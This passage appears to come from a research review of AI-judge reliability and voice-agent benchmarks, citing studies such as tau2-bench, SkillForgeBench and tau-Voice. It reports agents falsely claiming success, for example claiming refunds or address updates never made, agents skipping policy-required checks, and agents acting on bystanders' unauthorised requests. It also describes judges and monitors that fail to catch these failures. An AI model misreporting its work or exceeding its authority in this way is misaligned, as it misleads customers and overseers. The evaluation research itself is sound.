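Some failures are hard to detect because the agent reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench trials by agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended with the agent wrongly claiming to have done something, such as processing a refund. A program identified these false successes from phrases in the closing message, and its labels matched a person's in 91.5% of the 200 trials checked.

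Advani then tested whether five AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, could tell false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification, which the agents never saw.

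The main comparison left out failures in which the agent admitted it hadn't completed the task, which are probably easier to recognise. Im nevertheless cites the result as one about failed trials in general.

Confident wording explains part of the problem. On a 0-to-1 scale for completion, judges rated trials containing words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, regardless of the true outcome. But wording can't explain all of it, because the judges still stayed at or below 0.65 when the closing message was removed from one of the prompts.

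A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. It is fast and cheap to run, but it needs labelled examples of past failures, and agents built on new models may use different wording. Advani recommends using it to choose which trials to examine more closely.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline setting and 47% in retail, but only 3% in the telephone-company setting, where the customer can check the phone. The share also ranged from 13% to 79% across models. This variation lends some support to the earlier warning against using a single set of error rates for two agents. If one agent usually reports its failures and the other usually reports them as successes, the same judge will probably overrate the second.

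### What a correct final state can hide

An agent can also break the policy and still pass the state check. Rabinovich and colleagues call it a near miss when the agent makes the correct write without first checking something the policy requires. *PolicyGuide* measured near misses for a standard agent on τ²-bench. In trials that passed the state check, 25.4% of airline writes and 47.6% of retail writes were made without a lookup the policy required. The airline figure is higher than Rabinovich and colleagues' 8 to 17%, but the two studies used different agents.

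Advani also cites Cao and colleagues, who looked for a broader set of procedural violations, including invented statements to the customer. They found such violations in 27% to 78% of successful trials on the original τ-bench, although their method relies partly on AI judges.

So far, there is only weak evidence that a company can rely on the state check for results and an AI judge for procedure. Im cites an experiment by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the flaws in an agent's conduct when its final answer was correct.

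### Rules that undercount and judges that overcount

The main earlier comparison with human labels concerns agents that use websites. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trials by agents running on four models, with tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the trials. On a subset that two experts labelled, the two agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

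| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Passes, relative to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, the most precise judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| NNetNav, the least precise judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 1.57 |

The last column is the number of trials an evaluator passed divided by the number the experts passed, which equals recall divided by precision. The rules passed only two thirds as many trials as the experts did. A rule can miss a success if, for example, an agent asked to find a listing for a particular phone chooses a good one that the rule doesn't accept. The AI judges passed more trials than the experts did, and about 30% of the best judge's passes were wrong.

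Undercounting successes seems to be a smaller problem on τ²-bench, where the final state is a database that usually has one correct version. In Im's study, the state check passed about 53% of trials and human labelers passed 57%.

GPT-4o's precision also depended heavily on the task, falling from 94.6% on basic tasks in a workplace system to 63.0% on longer tasks in the same system. Judges were particularly bad at identifying side effects, such as buying an item nobody had asked for. When given a text description of the final page, GPT-4o mini caught 71% of them, but only 7% of its warnings were right. The agents and judges are now old, so the direction of the errors is more informative than their size.

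### Where judges came close to people

The most favourable result comes from *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 842 professional tasks with written procedures. The judge, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, checked the agent's transcript and final files against itemised criteria. On 50 tasks completed by Claude Opus 4.8, the judge matched human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as each disagreed with people.

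The strict score counts a task only if it meets every criterion. When Opus had the procedure, it scored 54% under human grading, and 52% and 56% in the judge's two runs. These averages can be close even if the judge is wrong about individual tasks, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a task has eight criteria and disagreements are independent, a 3.6% disagreement rate per criterion would lead to at least one disagreement in about a quarter of tasks.

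The judge, GPT-5.5, also drafted the tasks and criteria, which two experts then revised, so the criteria may have suited it unusually well. The human comparison covers only Opus's work, and the judge might make different errors when grading a weaker agent.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) reports a similar result for agents that operate a desktop computer. It tested whether agents would pursue a request blindly, for example by running an unknown script that deletes the user's files. The judge, o4-mini, received a short explanation of what to look for in each task. It agreed with the majority of three annotators on 93.75% of 48 trials. The published figures imply that it caught all 30 trials in which the majority saw blind behaviour and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 18. The researchers chose the input format that gave the highest agreement with people, so the result may slightly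 overstate that agreement.

### Unanimous panels and different reasons

Agreement among AI judges can help show which of their verdicts to trust. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut transcripts off at a risky moment, asked models for their next thought and action, and had five AI judges assess the responses. The judges' most common verdict matched the human label in 76.5% of 226 cases, and in 97.7% of the cases where all five agreed.

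The researchers deliberately included cases on which the judges disagreed, so 76.5% probably understates how often the panel would be right on ordinary cases. On the central question, whether the action was safe, the panel was right in 66 of 84 cases (78.6%). The published percentages imply that it was unanimous in 38 or 39 of the 84 and right in only about 63% of the rest, where random guessing would give 50%. A panel that is reliable only when it is unanimous still leaves people many cases to review.

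Judges that agree unanimously may also share a blind spot. In Im's study, the two weaker judges both passed most of the forbidden writes. Shang and colleagues tested for one shared bias, favouritism towards models from the judge's own company. Replacing the judge from the same company as a model changed that model's safety rate by at most 2 points.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested how 24 models behave in conversations that put pressure on them to lie, manipulate or resist correction. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5. On 50 conversations, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average of five human raters. When they grouped the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and the human raters agreed on 70% of the conversations. That figure is hard to generalise because the judge had considered 30 of the 50 conversations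 borderline.

The judge and the raters also marked which listed faults they had seen, but their marks agreed with an F1 score of only 0.11. If both had marked the same number of faults, about one in nine of each side's marks would have matched the other's. This judge's scores might work reasonably well for comparing models, but a developer who relied on its explanations could waste time fixing the wrong thing.

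### The same work before different judges

In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had three AI models judge the same GPT-5.2 answers to finance tasks. On questions that required finding company data, Gemini 3 Flash gave an average score of 78.2 out of 100, GPT-5.2 gave 50.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 49.4. On simulated cryptocurrency trading, where the score depends on returns and losses, switching judges changed the total by only 0.3 points.

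The researchers had no human labels for these answers, so the 28.8-point spread shows that at least one judge was far off, but not which one. The spread was only 6.4 points for options trading, where many answers are numbers that a judge can verify.

*SkillForgeBench* had a similar problem, even though its judge agreed very well with people. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced GPT-5.5 as judge, the strict completion score fell from 52% to 30% for Opus 4.8, from 42% to 28% for GLM-5.2 and from 20% to 8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The ranking stayed the same. People had given Opus 4.8 a score of 54%, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 was probably too strict. A company that required at least 50% before deployment would have approved Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 as judge but rejected it with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

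In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) provide the clearest test of how much a reference answer helps a judge. They asked coding agents to convert data from eight studies of mouse brains into a common format. Two experts then rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions, such as which recordings to exclude. Two AI agents, Claude and Codex, rated the same decisions twice, once with only the published paper and code, and once with the researchers' own solution as well. The table treats the first expert's ratings as correct.

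| Rater | Had the reference solution | Share of mistakes caught | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | No | 28% | 34% |
| Codex | No | 56% | 28% |
| Claude | Yes | 72% | 34% |
| Codex | Yes | 86% | 29% |
| Second expert | Yes | 60% | 62% |

Without the solution, both judges missed many mistakes and raised many false alarms, even though they could read the paper and the code. With it, they caught far more mistakes, but around 70% of their warnings were still false alarms. They often treated a harmless difference from the reference as an error. The second expert caught only 60% of the mistakes the first had identified, so part of the problem is that the decisions are debatable.

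### What accounts for the difference between studies

Raw agreement is a poor basis for comparing these studies because it depends on how often failures occur. The first expert found mistakes in 13% of the neuroscience decisions, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with that expert 87% of the time, more often than any of the AI judges did. Kappa partly corrects for this. Except for the *SkillForgeBench* figure, the kappas below are calculated from the researchers' published numbers.

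| Study and judge | What the judge had besides the transcript or the agent's work | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im, GPT-4.1-mini | The customer's instructions | 60% | 0.10 |
| Im, GPT-5.6 Sol | The customer's instructions | 74% | 0.46 |
| Im, GPT-5.6 Sol | The customer's instructions and the policy | 58% | 0.23 |
| Zhang and Branson, Claude | The paper and code | 84% | 0.22 |
| Zhang and Branson, Claude | The paper, the code and a reference solution | 79% | 0.35 |
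| Shayegani and colleagues, o4-mini | Hints specific to the task | 94% | 0.86 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Itemised criteria and the final files | 96% | 0.90 |

**A stronger model** helps in some cases. In Im's study, moving from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1 changed little, but GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better at judging whether the agent had handled the task. Stronger models released since then may do better still. Model strength can't be the main explanation for how well a judge performs, because o4-mini did very well in the desktop study, while Sol with the policy marked most of the good trials as failures.

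Itemised criteria seem to help when each item is a specific fact that the judge can check. In *Mind2Web 2*, for example, judges checked small claims against web pages, and *SkillForgeBench* also fits this pattern. But splitting a vague question into several vague parts achieves little, as with Advani's checklist prompt, the *TraderBench* rubrics, and the separate faults that Petrova and Burden listed for each conversation.

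**Access to evidence or a reference** has the most direct support, because Zhang and Branson changed only this. The reference solution raised kappa for both judges but lowered Claude's raw agreement, because Claude raised more false alarms on a set of mostly sound decisions. The policy document helped Im's judges much less. A judge given a policy still has to apply its conditions to the booking, whereas a reference solution provides the answer. Shi and colleagues' experiment also supports giving judges tools, though the gains were smallest on databases.

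AI judges' accuracy probably depends a great deal on the type of failure. A missing file is easy to notice, but a forbidden cancellation that the customer requested, or an unrequested purchase in an otherwise successful trial, looks like good work until someone compares it with the rules. Judges did badly on such failures in several settings, although no study tested one judge on a matched set of obvious and hidden failures.

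A judge's warnings are less likely to be right when failures are rare, even if the judge's abilities stay the same. With the reference solution, Codex caught 86% of mistakes and wrongly flagged 31% of acceptable decisions. Because mistakes were rare, only 29% of its warnings were right. At the same error rates, 74% of its warnings would have been right if half the decisions had been mistaken.

These causes overlap, and the studies also differ in their agents, tasks and annotators. The best-supported interpretation is that AI judges are reliable at checking specific facts when given the evidence, but unreliable at detecting on their own that a plausible action broke a rule.

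### How to validate a judge for a particular use

A company should start by deciding what it will use the judge for, because the figure that matters differs:

| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Estimating a pass rate | Sensitivity and specificity on a random sample of the agent's trials |
| Choosing between two agents | The same figures for each agent separately |
| Selecting conversations for human review | The share of serious failures among both flagged and unflagged conversations |
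| Blocking an action or a release | Missed serious failures and wrongly blocked good trials |

Each trial needs separate labels for whether the agent resolved the request and whether it followed the policy, as in Im's study. Two people should label the same trials independently, using the policy and the booking records but without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree, the company needs to clarify the criterion before attributing errors to the judge.

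A random sample may contain hardly any forbidden cancellations, so the company should also create some deliberately and see whether the judge catches them. A judge that catches 11 out of 11 could still miss up to about 24% in the long run, at 95% confidence. For the company to rule out a miss rate above 5%, the judge would have to catch 59 out of 59. The company also has to include similar legitimate cancellations, or a judge that fails everything will look perfect. It should estimate the overall pass rate from the random sample alone, without these added cases.

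Developers usually adjust a judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes. They should then measure its accuracy on trials they didn't use for the adjustment. They should also compare that accuracy with simple alternatives, such as passing every trial or checking the database with code.

An AI judge that is too inaccurate to act alone can still reduce the number of conversations people need to review. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 conversations contain a forbidden cancellation, and that a judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 1,160 conversations, 180 of them correctly. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations would read about 12% of the total and find 90% of the forbidden cancellations. If the judge instead automatically reinstated the booking in every conversation it flagged, about 84% of the reinstatements would be mistakes.

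The company should keep its labelled trials and run the judge on them again whenever the judge's model, prompt or method of shortening transcripts changes. It should also label some trials from each new version of the agent.

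## Voice agents and the automated evaluators built for them

A telephone agent can fail for every reason a chat agent can, plus some that arise only in speech. Researchers have moved customer-service benchmarks into simulated calls to measure these failures, and several companies sell AI systems that make and grade test calls. The agents have improved very quickly, but the evidence that the graders work is much weaker.

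### What can go wrong in one call

Suppose a customer phones the airline from a busy kitchen to cancel an insured trip because of illness, which the policy allows. The caller spells out the reservation code, K4BTND, but the agent hears K4DTND.

Speech recognisers are usually judged by word error rate, which treats every word as equally important and is therefore a poor guide to how well they capture exact values. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) used 300 recordings of people reading out values such as phone numbers and file paths. Two recognisers both had word error rates near 10%, but one got 87.3% of the values exactly right and the other 78.8%. Every character in a code must be correct, so a recogniser that gets each character right 97% of the time gets a six-character code right only 83% of the time, if errors are independent. Bhosale, Rajgarhia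 and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEXWORLD*, tested five commercial voice agents over simulated telephone lines and found that the agents misheard about one spoken credential in six.

A misheard date is more dangerous than a misheard reservation code. The wrong code usually matches no reservation, so the agent can detect the error, but the wrong date is often valid. In an example from OpenAI's guide to evaluating voice agents, the caller wants a restaurant table on 6 August, and one error to check for is a booking on 7 August.

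On the second attempt, the agent finds the trip and starts to read out the details, as the policy requires. The caller interrupts after the first flight to ask about the refund. The agent should answer and then return to the flights it hasn't read out. To do that, it has to track how much the caller heard. This may be less than the agent has sent, because some audio can still be waiting to play when the caller interrupts.

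*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by interrupting five voice agents while they reported a list of five results. On average, the agents resumed the report in 74% of cases after a request to pause but in only 49% after a question, although they always answered the question. GPT-Realtime-2 never resumed after a question and left out 80% of the information, while the newer GPT-Live-1 left out 7%. If the airline's agent leaves out the remaining flights, a caller who then says "yes" has agreed to something they never heard.

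Next, somebody else in the kitchen says, "Just cancel both trips." The agent should ignore this, but many agents respond to almost any sound. In the τ-Voice benchmark, Sierra measured how often agents ignored coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people. OpenAI's model ignored them 6% of the time, compared with 54% for Google's and 57% for xAI's. OpenAI's model was also the quickest and most responsive of the three, so a test that scored only responsiveness would have ranked it first.

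Finally, the caller agrees to the cancellation, the agent calls the tool, and the caller says, "Stop, wait." The agent falls silent immediately, but the cancellation still goes through a few seconds later. The agent would get full marks on a test that measures only how fast it stops talking.

He et al. studied part of this problem by giving their simulated tools running times of 5 to 60 seconds. When callers withdrew one of five requests while the tools were running, four of the agents correctly left the withdrawn request's result out of their report in 85 to 95% of cases, while GPT-Live-1 did so in 40%. Each agent was tested on only 20 cases. The measure covers what the agent reported but not whether it stopped the action, which matters far more when the request is to cancel a flight.

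### How τ-Voice simulates a caller

In Sierra's simulated caller, GPT-4.1 writes each remark as a person might say it, with hesitations and with "at" in place of the @ sign. A speech synthesiser reads it in one of seven voices. A program then adds background noise, coughs, passing remarks and gaps in the signal, and reduces the audio to telephone quality.

The caller normally waits for a second of silence before replying. While the agent is talking, one language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether the caller should murmur agreement.

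The simulation advances in steps of 200 milliseconds. In each step, both sides send and receive 200 milliseconds of audio, so they can talk at once. The clock stops while the caller's model works out what to say, so Sierra can use a capable but slow model as the caller without creating silences in the audio the agent receives. The method doesn't suit every agent. GPT-Live-1 needs a continuous stream of audio, so He and colleagues had to run it in real time.

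The simulated caller is easier to deal with than a real one because it is patient, has a perfect memory, and reads the agent's replies as text instead of listening to them. Reading the text probably did little harm, since two people could understand the agent's speech in all 91 calls they reviewed. Tools also return their results instantly, so τ-Voice can't reproduce the cancellation that continues after the agent stops talking.

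Sierra kept the state check from the text benchmark but changed how it checks that the agent told the caller the required facts. The text version looks for exact strings, which works badly for speech because an agent may say a price in several ways. The voice version uses an AI judge for this check instead.

### Speech compared with text

Sierra tested three speech models released between December 2025 and February 2026. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed. For the voice agents, the first figure is for clean audio with American accents and no interruptions. The second is for calls with noise, varied accents and interruptions.

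| | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google, voice | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 45% / 30% | 71% / 45% | 48% / 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 28% / 30% | 48% / 40% | 46% / 36% |
| Telephone company | 90% | 34% | 20% / 18% | 28% / 21% | 58% / 40% |
| **Average** | **85%** | **54%** | **31% / 26%** | **49% / 35%** | **51% / 38%** |

Even in clean audio, the best voice agent, xAI's, scored 34 points below GPT-5. Much of that gap may come from weaker reasoning rather than from speech. GPT-5 reasons at length before it replies, which a model in a live conversation has little time to do. GPT-4.1 doesn't, and it averaged 54%, only 3 points above xAI's 51%. On the telephone-company tasks, xAI's agent beat GPT-4.1 by 24 points.

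Comparing each voice agent with itself gives a cleaner estimate of what difficult audio costs: 5 points for Google, 14 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI. Sierra also added the difficulties one at a time on the retail tasks:

| Calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and side remarks | 33% | 57% | 52% |
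| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents hardly affected the score of Google's agent but lowered xAI's score by 18 points. Each figure comes from 114 tasks, so small differences, including xAI's apparent gain from interruptions, may be due to chance. A synthesiser produced the accents, so the results may not carry over exactly to people who speak that way. Companies still have good reason to test their own agents with a variety of speakers, especially given the large differences between groups of people in the text experiments.

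### Whose fault the failures were

A failed call may be the caller's fault, so two people listened to 91 failed calls and labelled the first critical error in each. They initially agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion. They blamed the agent for 34 of the 43 failures in clean audio (79%) and for 43 of the 48 that appeared only with realistic audio (90%).

These percentages probably overstate the agent's share of failures in general. To find failures specific to speech, Sierra took the clean-audio cases only from tasks that two text models had both passed. That removes many tasks with wrong answer keys or instructions that confuse the simulated customer. The realistic-audio cases came from tasks that most voice agents had passed in clean audio, which has much the same effect. The selection suits Sierra's purpose, but the results don't measure how often the simulator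 is at fault across all 278 tasks.

Of the 91 failures, 26 came from mishearing, 29 from errors in the agent's reasoning, and 12 from the agent inventing something. In one call, the agent told the customer that it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't called any tool. Better speech recognition alone would therefore leave many of the failures in place. Mishearing could still block a call early on, because agents often failed to get a name or email address right even when the caller spelled it, and then couldn't do anything else.

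### How far the gap has closed

The March figures are already out of date. On Sierra's leaderboard, the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Most of that rise, 29 points, came when xAI added explicit reasoning to its speech model, which fits the idea that weak reasoning caused much of the original gap.

In September OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, which handles the conversation but can pass difficult reasoning and tool calls to a text model. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), it ranked first on Sierra's voice tasks when paired with GPT-6 Astra. He et al. cite a leaderboard score of 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 on the English tasks at the end of October, almost the same as GPT-5's text score in the March study.

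The best voice agent has caught up with the text agent that Sierra originally used for comparison. Speech may still lower scores, though, because text models have improved too. A fair comparison would be between GPT-Live-1 with Astra and Astra alone on the same tasks. Sierra also corrected many of the tasks in 2026, which could have raised scores without any change in the agents.

Scores for the same model also vary between testers. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Grok Voice Think Fast scored 52.1%, not 67%, when the independent firm Artificial Analysis ran τ-Voice. With 278 tasks, a 15-point difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the settings or model version probably differed. A vendor's score may therefore not be comparable with one from another tester.

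Rankings also depend on the test. Riley (2026) reported on the technology news site SiliconANGLE in October that Grok Voice 3.0 had beaten OpenAI's and Google's models on a general index of speech models. When callers changed their requests in *Joi-Bench-Task*, the same model reported every required result in only 50 to 65% of cases, while the much older GPT-Realtime 1.5 did so in 75 to 80%.

### Repeated calls and checked callers

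EVA-Bench, from the software company ServiceNow, has 213 business scenarios. It checks each conversation and reruns it if the simulated caller made a mistake, so that the agent doesn't lose points for the caller's error. These reruns could also remove some of the awkward behaviour that real callers show, as the filter for careless participants might have done in the text experiments.

EVA-Bench scores accuracy and conversation quality separately, and runs each scenario several times. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that no system in EVA-Bench's original study scored above 0.5 on both.

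In December, *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) presented ServiceNow's extension of the test to nine languages. According to *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written summary of the results, accuracy for the six systems was 17 points lower on average than in English. The gap was 6 points for German, 26 for Korean and 35 for Japanese, so an English score is evidently a poor guide to performance in Japanese.

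In *DUPLEXWORLD*, Bhosale and colleagues tested the reliability of voice agents by running 144 scenarios five times each under realistic conditions. The scenarios covered banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and walking directions. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the highest average success rate, 49.0%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 followed with 43.3%, but its chance of succeeding in all of three attempts at the same scenario was 21.2%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every scenario, with independent trials, that chance would have been about 8%. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, so a company could learn which requests to send to a person.

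The same model's success rate ranged from 20.0% in banking to 67.4% in travel with the same harness, scoring method and types of conversation, so the average across domains is of little use to a bank.

Conversational skill was a poor guide to whether a voice agent could complete tasks. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic ignored 96% or more of distractions and took turns reasonably well, but it completed about 1% of tasks, largely because it did so little. In the travel scenarios, the right course is usually to change nothing, so a passive agent could pass if the scoring checked only the state. Nova 2 Sonic rarely passed these scenarios because the scoring can also require particular tool calls and statements.

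Bhosale and colleagues measured how well the simulated callers kept to their goals but didn't discard calls in which the callers strayed. AI judges score some parts of the benchmark, including the flow of the conversation, and the researchers haven't yet compared those judges with human raters.

### When several people are talking

The bystander in the kitchen had no authority over the booking. In other calls, two people may both be customers, each with their own request and permissions. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 such scenarios and varies the number of speakers, the naturalness of the speech and the amount of follow-up to produce 800 cases. A separate simulator plays each person and is given only that person's goals and what they could have heard.

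The main score is strict. For a group of people U,

$$\text{JTS}=S\times P\times\prod_{u\in U}V_u,$$

where S is 1 if the final state and the required tool calls are right, P is 1 if the agent kept everyone's private information private, and V is 1 for each person whose request the agent handled properly. Proper handling can mean refusing the request or ignoring a remark meant for someone else. One failure makes the whole score zero.

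The best of 13 agents succeeded in 65.4% of cases with tools and 62.2% of cases without them. No open-weight model reached 20%. All the capable agents scored lower with larger groups, partly because each extra person adds another chance to fail.

An agent can also reach the right final state by an unauthorised route. For example, it might cancel a booking at a bystander's request just before the customer asks for the same thing. The tools in *μ-Bench* don't check the agent's claim about who made a request, so they don't block such a call. A second score, Pure JTS, therefore fails any trial with an unauthorised call, whatever the result. The state check in τ-bench would miss this error.

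### How much of the evidence checks results

Negi and colleagues surveyed 136 papers and other works published up to 2 October 2026. Only 13 of the 91 that evaluate voice systems check the state of a database or the actions the system executed.

That figure makes the field look worse than it is, because many of the 91 benchmarks test only the timing of a system's speech or how it handles an interruption, and so have no outcome to check. Of the 21 that do test outcomes, 13 check the state or the executed actions. The shortage of real speech is more serious. Only 5 of the 21 use recordings of people, and only one of those 5 executes the tool calls, using simulated services. Only 2 of the 26 benchmarks with several speakers check the state.

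An AI assistant proposed many of the works and drafted many of the classifications, which an author then accepted. The survey also counts a check as absent if the paper doesn't mention it. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the shortage also appears in the peer-reviewed work alone (3 of 31).

Benchmarks that don't check the outcome often check whether the agent chose the right tool, which can be misleading. In the survey's audit, NemotronLabs VoiceChat had an F1 score of 82.5% for choosing tools, but it got the whole request exactly right, with every tool and detail correct, only 33.0% of the time. An agent that calls the cancellation tool with the wrong code, K4DTND, has chosen the right tool but will cancel either nothing or the wrong trip.

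A benchmark that uses recordings of natural, hesitant speech shows the same pattern. On the *FDB v3 demo* page, GPT-Realtime had the highest accuracy scores, with 0.876 for choosing tools and 0.680 for filling in the details. It got 60% of requests fully right.

Even a perfect call is only evidence of what the agent asked for. The booking system may reject the request or fail halfway through.

### A proposed reporting standard

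Negi and colleagues propose a reporting standard called TRG (timing, recovery and grounded outcome) to make such gaps visible. It has a fourth part for conversations with several people.

| Part | What a report must give | In the kitchen call |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The delay, with its start and end points and the slowest cases; whether the agent chose suitable moments to speak | Time from the end of the refund question to the start of the answer |
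| Recovery | The kind of interruption, and whether the agent restored both the conversation and the task | Whether the agent went back to the unread flights |
| Grounded outcome | Outside evidence of the final state, including proof that nothing changed when no action was due | The reservation record after the call |
| Several people | Whether the agent spoke, kept quiet, shared information and acted only as each person's authority allowed | Whether the bystander's remark changed a booking |

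The standard also requires every result to include the language, accents, noise and grading method. It sets no pass mark and produces no overall score, so a report can comply fully even if the agent performs terribly.

Negi and colleagues applied it to three reports chosen for their different designs and ten chosen at random, and all 13 failed. None of the three measured the state of the task after an interruption, and none of the ten checked any external state. One of the three described a system that learned to use tools, but whose rate of starting to talk while the user paused rose from 53% to 68%. Reporting only the improvement in tool use would have hidden this.

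The audits show that the standard can be used to find omissions. No one has tested whether adopting it would lead to better decisions, and a standard that everyone fails may be too demanding for some uses. Still, the four parts are a sensible list of questions for a company to ask the vendor when buying a voice agent.

### Three commercial testing platforms

Few companies will build their own simulator like Sierra's, but several firms sell platforms that call a customer's voice agent, play different callers and grade the results. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these platforms: Evalion, Coval and Cekura.

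To test the simulated callers, the study had each platform call the same customer-support agent from a financial-services provider, using the same scenarios and personalities. People then listened to pairs of calls and chose the better one on points such as naturalness and faithfulness to the scenario, making 21,600 judgments in total. Evalion scored 61.0 out of 100, Coval 48.9 and Cekura 43.0. These scores are less certain than the number of judgments might suggest, because ten people answered many questions about each pair and the study covered only 45 simulations.

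To test the graders, the researchers had ten people label each of 60 calls. The labels covered customer satisfaction and five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent closed the call properly and avoided repeating itself. On the yes-or-no questions the platforms did as follows:

| Platform | Agreement with people | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evalion | 86.7% | 0.919 |
| Cekura | 75.7% | 0.842 |
| Coval | 62.7% | 0.728 |

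Three of the five authors worked for Evalion. The paper's abstract also overstates Evalion's lead. It compares Evalion's F1 of 0.92 with "0.73 for others", but only Coval scored 0.73. For the simulated callers, it gives 0.43 for the other platforms, although Coval scored 0.49.

A more basic problem is that most of the calls were good. People gave the positive answer 76.7% to 95.0% of the time, depending on the question. A program that always gave that answer would have an F1 between 0.87 and 0.97 on each question, which is better than either rival's overall score and about as good as Evalion's.

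Andrés and colleagues prefer F1 to accuracy because accuracy can mislead when labels are so unbalanced, but F1 has the same weakness when the common answer counts as the positive one. Evalion's recall of 0.918 means that it recognised about 92% of good results, since the positive answer is the good one. Andrés and colleagues mistakenly take it to mean that only 8% of problems would go undetected.

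The published accuracy and recall suggest that Evalion caught about 60% of the faults and Coval about 75%. Evalion may still be the better grader overall, because Coval also seems to have rejected about 40% of the good results. But a company that mainly wants to catch bad calls might reasonably prefer Coval, even though it ranked last.

The choice of calls may also have helped Evalion. The researchers favoured calls in which the simulated caller had followed the scenario closely. Evalion's callers did this best, so its grader may have judged a disproportionate number of its own calls. The study tested only one agent, so the ranking needs independent replication on several agents, with many more failed calls, before a buyer relies on it.

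### What a transcript leaves out

The comparison was also unequal because the people had to listen to at least 80% of each recording, with a transcript beside it, while the platforms received only transcripts. Some of the platforms' disagreements with people could therefore come from not having the audio.

A transcript of the kitchen call leaves out information a judge needs. If it comes from the agent's own speech recogniser, it records the misheard code, K4DTND, as what the caller said, so the failed lookup seems to be the caller's mistake. A second recogniser might correct the code or introduce a new error. A plain transcript also puts overlapping remarks one after another and omits pauses, so a judge can't tell that the agent talked over the caller or left five seconds of silence. It may not separate the caller from the person across the kitchen, and it doesn't record tone of voice, so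 "great, thanks" looks the same whether the caller is pleased or furious.

How much this matters depends on the question. On customer satisfaction, Evalion's scores correlated with the listeners' scores at 0.755 (a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.85 for 60 calls). The words evidently carry much of the information people use to judge satisfaction, but they are much less likely to reveal a misheard code or a badly timed interruption.

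Timing doesn't need an AI judge if the harness logs when each side spoke, because a program can then measure silences and overlaps directly, as in τ-Voice. For other aspects of the call, OpenAI's guide recommends checking the original audio, what the caller finally wanted, the actual tool call, the final state and the spoken confirmation. These checks distinguish an agent that misheard the date from one that heard it correctly but booked the wrong day.

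### Judges that listen to the recording

In November, Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* (2026) introduced four AI judges that can listen to a whole call. They assess whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supported its statements, whether the customer was satisfied, and whether the conversation was coherent. The judges can also read tool calls and their results.

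Microsoft compared the task-completion judge's verdicts with the benchmark's pass-or-fail labels on more than 1,000 τ-Voice calls. With the audio and the tool records, the judge matched the labels 79.8% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passed and failed calls, was 79.7%. A judge that passes every call would score 50% on that measure, so this one can clearly distinguish success from failure.

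It is still wrong about one call in five, so its accuracy is below the 85% that Lee and colleagues calculated a balanced judge needs to estimate a pass rate more precisely than hand labelling alone. When Microsoft ran the judge twice on the same calls, 8.1% of the verdicts changed. Those changes imply an error rate of at least 4%, well below one in five, so the judge probably repeats most of its errors, and a second run wouldn't remove them.

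Two features of the test make the result hard to apply to a company's own calls. Microsoft removed calls whose correct label couldn't be determined from the judge's evidence. That is fair for measuring how well the judge uses evidence, but a live service will have such calls. Microsoft also compared giving the judge audio and tool records with giving it audio and a transcript that included those records, and found almost no difference. The judge had the recording both times, so the comparison can't show whether listening helped. Much of the 80% could come from reading the tool results.

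An audio judge can also mishear. Microsoft's test used gpt-realtime-1.5 as the judge, the same OpenAI model that Sierra tested as an agent in the March study. If an agent built on that model hears a B as a D, a judge built on it may well do the same and miss the error.

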